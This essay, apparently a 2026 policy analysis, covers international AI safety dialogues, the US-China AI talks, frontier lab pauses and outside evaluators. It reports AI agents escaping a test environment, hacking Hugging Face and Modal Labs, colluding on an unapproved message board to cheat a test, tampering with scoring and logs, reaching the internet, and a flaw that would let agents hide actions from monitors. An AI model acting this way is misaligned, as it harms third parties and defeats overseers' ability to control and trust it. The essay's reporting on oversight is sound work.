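*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of its advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, but the independent experts led by Bengio had full discretion over its content. By contrast, governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries line by line, so they can weaken a conclusion but find it harder to disown one afterwards.

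The United States refused to back the 2026 edition of Bengio's report, according to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a newsletter that criticised the decision. China and Britain were among the backers. The report was still published, but the refusal matters because the ozone assessments gained much of their authority from the main governments' support.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly passed resolution 79/325, which created a second scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting for governments to discuss AI policy. The Secretary-General proposes 40 experts after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. Governments therefore have the final say over who sits on the panel, but the resolution does not give them the power to approve its reports line by line. It calls for an annual summary that is relevant to policy but does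 not prescribe any.

The first of the annual meetings took place in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who stressed adoption and economic growth. Safety experts had a formal route to governments, but the officials they addressed mostly had other priorities.

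Singapore organised a meeting of scientists in May 2026 with a more modest aim, to increase public and private investment in safety research. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists participants from Chinese universities, the Chinese company Huawei and Japan's AI safety institute. Governments that disagree about limits on AI may still be willing to pay for research.

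### The official talks of 2026

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that President Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping had agreed to start the dialogue at a summit in Washington. The White House said it would meet by November. The two leaders also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. China's foreign ministry presented both agreements as part of an eight-point consensus, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The summit also produced an arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods.

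The two governments had already held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, two months after the scientists met in Beijing. But Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) links the Geneva meeting to an understanding the two presidents reached in San Francisco in November 2023, so the presidents had agreed to talk before the red lines existed. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new round of talks. Officials discussed AI in New York four days before the September summit, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

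The best evidence about unofficial talks comes from KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), a report by NPR, the American public broadcaster. Sarah Beran, a China specialist in President Biden's White House, described how officials used such talks after China cut off military contacts in 2022. They floated ideas about who should talk and on what topics, then negotiated over those ideas through official channels. Her account is unusually good evidence because she worked for the decision-maker and could say what the government took from the meetings. However, she described a government using unofficial talks to get something it already wanted.

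In 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, said years of quiet unofficial dialogue had made this agreement possible. He took part in such talks himself, so he may overrate their influence. Each government also had an obvious reason of its own to keep control of its nuclear weapons.

Before the September summit, NPR interviewed Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, and Beran, the incoming head of the National Committee on US-China Relations, which runs some of the unofficial talks. Neither claimed that these talks had prepared the 2026 dialogue. Sacks had attended several substantive discussions in Shanghai and Beijing that summer, but some participants in unofficial talks said the Trump administration engaged with them less than earlier administrations had. Beran said the committee was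 considering how to use whatever the presidents said as a starting point for its next meeting, in which case politicians would be setting the agenda for the experts.

The attack on Hugging Face is at least as plausible a reason for an incident channel as anything scientists said in private. Both leaders also wanted to steady a relationship strained by trade disputes. If unofficial talks did contribute, they most likely helped with the details, which the governments still have to settle. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one warns the other. He adds that technical staff would have to run the channel.

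On 10 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Beran's National Committee that Trump's next meeting with Xi would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The event gave the experts contact with a senior official, but the governments had already made their agreement.

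Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human being involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported no separate session of the AI dialogue. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carried the Chinese account, in which Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. The leaders had about an hour and also discussed trade and Taiwan, so they can't have discussed AI in much detail.

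### Whether the scientists can speak freely and reach the right people

The Chinese government can punish its scientists for what they say abroad or sign at home, and many of the Chinese signatories work for state universities or state-supported institutes. There is no public evidence that the government chose the IDAIS participants or edited their statements, but it would not need to if they censored themselves. Xi and the Chinese signatories have both called for human control of AI. He may be following their advice, or they may have signed because they knew the position was acceptable to the government. Their dependence on the state could also help them reach its leaders, as it did for Soviet scientists at Pugwash.

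Public statements make this problem worse. Sacks told NPR that people speak more candidly in private talks because they do not have to reach a public consensus. IDAIS publishes signed statements, so its talks lose some of that candour, but other people can cite and check its proposals.

Some signatories also have a commercial interest. Zhang Peng and Li Hang worked for companies that develop AI, as did two people who signed in Venice: Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic. They may prefer rules their employers can easily meet, but they are also among the few signatories who could promote a proposal inside a company. No head of an American frontier lab has signed any of the statements.

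Limited access to officials is a more serious weakness, especially in Washington. The organisers describe meetings with senior officials in China but none with senior American officials, and they have never held a dialogue in the United States. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in separate unofficial talks, told NPR that such talks need some support from both governments and cannot make up for a lack of leadership.

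The organisers have answered some of this indirectly in their published accounts. The Safe AI Forum refuses money from AI labs, which protects the organisation from conflicts of interest but does not remove those of signatories whom the labs employ. As evidence of access, the organisers can cite the officials and executives who heard the Beijing and Shanghai statements in person. The Beijing signatories also wrote that "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War. That claim fairly gives governments part of the credit, but it does not show that today's scientists have comparable influence. An official from either government could provide much better evidence by describing what that government had taken from a dialogue, as Beran did for the military talks.

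## Company pauses and calls to slow AI development in 2026

The scientists who met in Beijing and Venice wanted governments to set limits on AI companies. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic set some limits on themselves by pausing parts of their training and holding back new models. OpenAI's pauses mostly followed security failures in its own systems. Leaders of both companies argued that the whole industry might have to slow down. The companies also promised to let third-party evaluators work inside their offices. The evaluators gained much more access than before, mainly at Anthropic, but no power to delay a model.

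### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their scores on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its training.

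METR responded within days by calling for independent investigations of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wanted companies to log every case and let outsiders find out what in a model's training had led to the worst ones. OpenAI then let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigate. Greenblatt (2026) summarised their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents, each in its own test environment, communicated through a message board that nobody at OpenAI had approved. Within four hours they had worked out a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with the logs.

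The investigators initially had two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. There was so much material that the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. But they said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. They published on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI announced the attack.

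### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of frontier labs published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The signatories wanted the means to slow this research if necessary, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They argued that the tools would not be ready in time if work on them began too late.

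All the signatories worked for companies that build frontier models. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller firms, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed. Fortune reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the letter. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that pacing AI would be necessary "at some point in the future" and offered to contribute to work led by the American government.

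Companies could easily endorse this letter because it required no sacrifice from them. Unlike the biologists of 1974, the signatories did not stop their own work. They also addressed their request to the government rather than their employers, so they did not use the bargaining power that Google's staff had used against Project Maven. Some of the signatories ran the companies, so the letter is hard to describe as pressure from below.

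### Amodei's three steps and the White House accord

Amodei had been worried about the speed of AI before the July attack. In June, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, J. R. R. Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a full day to say hello. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed three steps:

1. Labs should let outside evaluators work inside them, with access similar to an employee's.
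2. Labs should coordinate the pace at which they develop more capable models.
3. Governments should cooperate on the problem internationally.

Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one it could take alone. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would take it too. Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also supported the call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it.

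On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that Trump described it as a commitment to "self-police". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and nobody can enforce it in court. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the accord's advice that companies should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". This is a much looser commitment than Amodei's, because a company could meet it by showing an auditor a few documents, whereas an evaluator with an employee's access could look for problems the company had not mentioned.

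### What the evaluators received

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI at first wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared reports would reveal trade secrets (carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). Anthropic became more flexible during negotiations, and that month it gave up any right to veto METR's findings. It also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. However, Anthropic chose METR, whereas regulators choose bank examiners and the bank can't send them away.

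OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (which analyses their internal workings). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its agreement in unusual detail. The table compares four of the arrangements at the two companies.

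| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, through six staff with company laptops and desks. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits | Its own findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Only what Anthropic approves |
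| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, through a team of six over four months | Two reports. It can use what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests and a handful of models, for six weeks from early December | Its findings on released models only, after OpenAI has requested redactions |

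Anthropic has therefore carried out its pledge with one evaluator, but OpenAI has not yet carried out Altman's. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and none of the four groups can read the company's internal messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, the evaluators must bring OpenAI in before any substantial conversation. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader study.

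OpenAI told NPR that the industry has no standards for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That is reasonable for a pilot, and Transluce plans a longer study in early 2027. But Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented the programme as a way to meet its White House accord commitments and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. He adds that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies.

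OpenAI's treatment of its staff may discourage them from helping outside evaluators. In October it fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. The evidence to settle this is not public. Whatever the reason for the firings, remaining employees may be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

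How evaluators should be paid is also unsettled. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI except to cover computing, equipment and a temporary workspace. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluations, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab while doing other significant business with it.

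### METR's findings at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published an outside assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Over 11 weeks from August, a small team examined benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, and data on computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said this work had begun well before Amodei's pledge and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

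METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

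These numbers matter because Anthropic's safety policy imposes extra duties once AI has doubled the rate of progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has multiplied the rate by about 1.7, just short of the threshold. The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 at the two ends of METR's confidence interval. METR's estimates therefore don't settle whether AI has reached the threshold, and the answer depends on who makes the judgement.

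METR disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further and thought Anthropic had already reached the "dramatic acceleration" described in its policy. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

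Anthropic could not stop METR from publishing these conclusions, but readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but it means that labs will often have the most reason to withhold information about a dangerous speed-up.

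### The pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves what to pause and when to start again.

| Date | Company | What it paused | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and the need for stronger controls |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests |
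| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests |
| November to at least January | Anthropic | The main training of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | Security, alignment and detection of misuse |

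The September pause shows how much control OpenAI kept. When it announced the pause, OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training after 11 days. It announced this on 23 October, three weeks after the restart.

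A day earlier, METR and Redwood had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, which found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI had therefore designed the test for resuming, decided it had passed and resumed training, all without a public check.

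Anthropic's decision in November was different because no incident had forced it. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the delay to safety and security concerns. The company also paused general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving the models to safety and security work, and was transferring more than 100 other employees. It also reports that smaller research projects continued, which Amodei admitted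 would make up for some of the delay.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period before a new model that advances the frontier can help with research on later models. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, roughly one every six weeks. At that pace, a model that waits 14 days can still help build the next one for four weeks, but a 60-day wait would end only after the next one was finished.

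### Why the companies paused

Security incidents are the best explanation for OpenAI's pauses. Each pause began after a specific failure, Altman linked the first one to the attack, and the repairs addressed what had gone wrong. After the September escape, for example, OpenAI blocked internet access from its research systems. The Associated Press reported that the September pause also came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites. That disclosure may have affected when OpenAI announced the pause, but by the company's account the pause had begun on 20 September.

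Outside experts had less influence on these decisions. OpenAI had already paused before METR and Redwood published their Hugging Face report on 26 August, and it restarted its largest training run two days later. The investigators may have given OpenAI useful advice in private. Years of warnings from the AI safety community may also have made managers quicker to see an escaped agent as a serious danger rather than an ordinary software fault. Internal messages from July could show whether this happened, but OpenAI has not published them.

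Pressure from staff probably mattered more at Anthropic. CNBC notes that Amodei wrote his September essay after researchers had left the company and spoken publicly about threats to human survival. But he had already signed the employees' letter in July, so the departures may have affected the timing of his essay more than his views. No group of employees at either company is known to have refused to train a model.

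Legal exposure grew steadily as the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into the leading labs and, in mid-November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit came too late to explain any of OpenAI's pauses, and OpenAI had been negotiating with evaluators since at least October. But lawyers could have expected such a suit much earlier, and a company is harder to defend if it keeps running a system it knows is unsafe.

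Competition should have discouraged all the pauses. Anthropic's delay is the most informative because, when the company removed its pledge to pause in February, it argued that stopping alone would only help less careful rivals. Nine months later it delayed a model alone, while Google was releasing new ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic was better placed to delay than most, because it already had several unreleased models and had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market on 19 November.

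Expert argument is a more likely cause here than in OpenAI's case, because Anthropic had no incident to respond to. METR had published its findings on acceleration 25 days before the announcement and would have discussed them with Anthropic earlier. But Amodei had called for a slower pace before METR finished its study, and he is himself one of the experts. The delay is good evidence that a lab's leader accepted some loss to act on safety arguments, but much weaker evidence that anyone outside the company persuaded him.

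### Resistance

The American government did not want a slowdown. Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and CNBC reported that he intended to let the companies regulate themselves. Amodei came to think voluntary measures were not enough. In his November essay he proposed federal laws requiring risk assessments before training, outside tests, evaluators inside the labs and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. He would also let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence.

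Some smaller companies saw this as an attempt to shut them out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, said that only rich labs could afford the lawyers such rules would require, so the established firms would end up writing the rules. He also objected that Amodei, who had said a great deal about controlling AI, had said nothing about controlling the officials who would hold power over it. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, a partisan site hostile to the proposals, reports these objections and notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

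Le Pogam's worry about regulators is fair, because an agency with the power to stop a model can also use that power to favour a company. His point about incumbents applies less well to the proposed waiting period, which would most burden the labs that use AI most heavily in their own research. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic is one of them. Anthropic would still gain something from such a law, because its American competitors would have to slow down too.

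### Expert influence or company control

The evaluators' access is the best evidence that experts gained influence, because their request is on record, they could reach the decision-maker, and the company changed its position. In July, METR asked for independent investigations. Anthropic first sought much more control, but by October METR had staff inside the company and could publish without its permission. A year earlier, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5. Public pressure after the attacks made the concession more attractive to Anthropic, but it could have granted only weaker terms, like those OpenAI later offered.

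OpenAI's programme looks more like formal co-optation. The company used the language of independent assessment while choosing the assessors, their subjects and most of the people they could interview. Its stronger September promise also gave way to an accord that was easier to meet. The evaluators have partly protected themselves by publishing their terms. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that committee acts on an unwelcome finding, the arrangement will have given outsiders more influence than its critics expect.

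Experts gained the ability to see more and to embarrass a lab, but neither company has given any outsider a part in deciding whether to train or release a model. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. METR can publish its opinion of that progress, but Anthropic will decide whether it is good enough.
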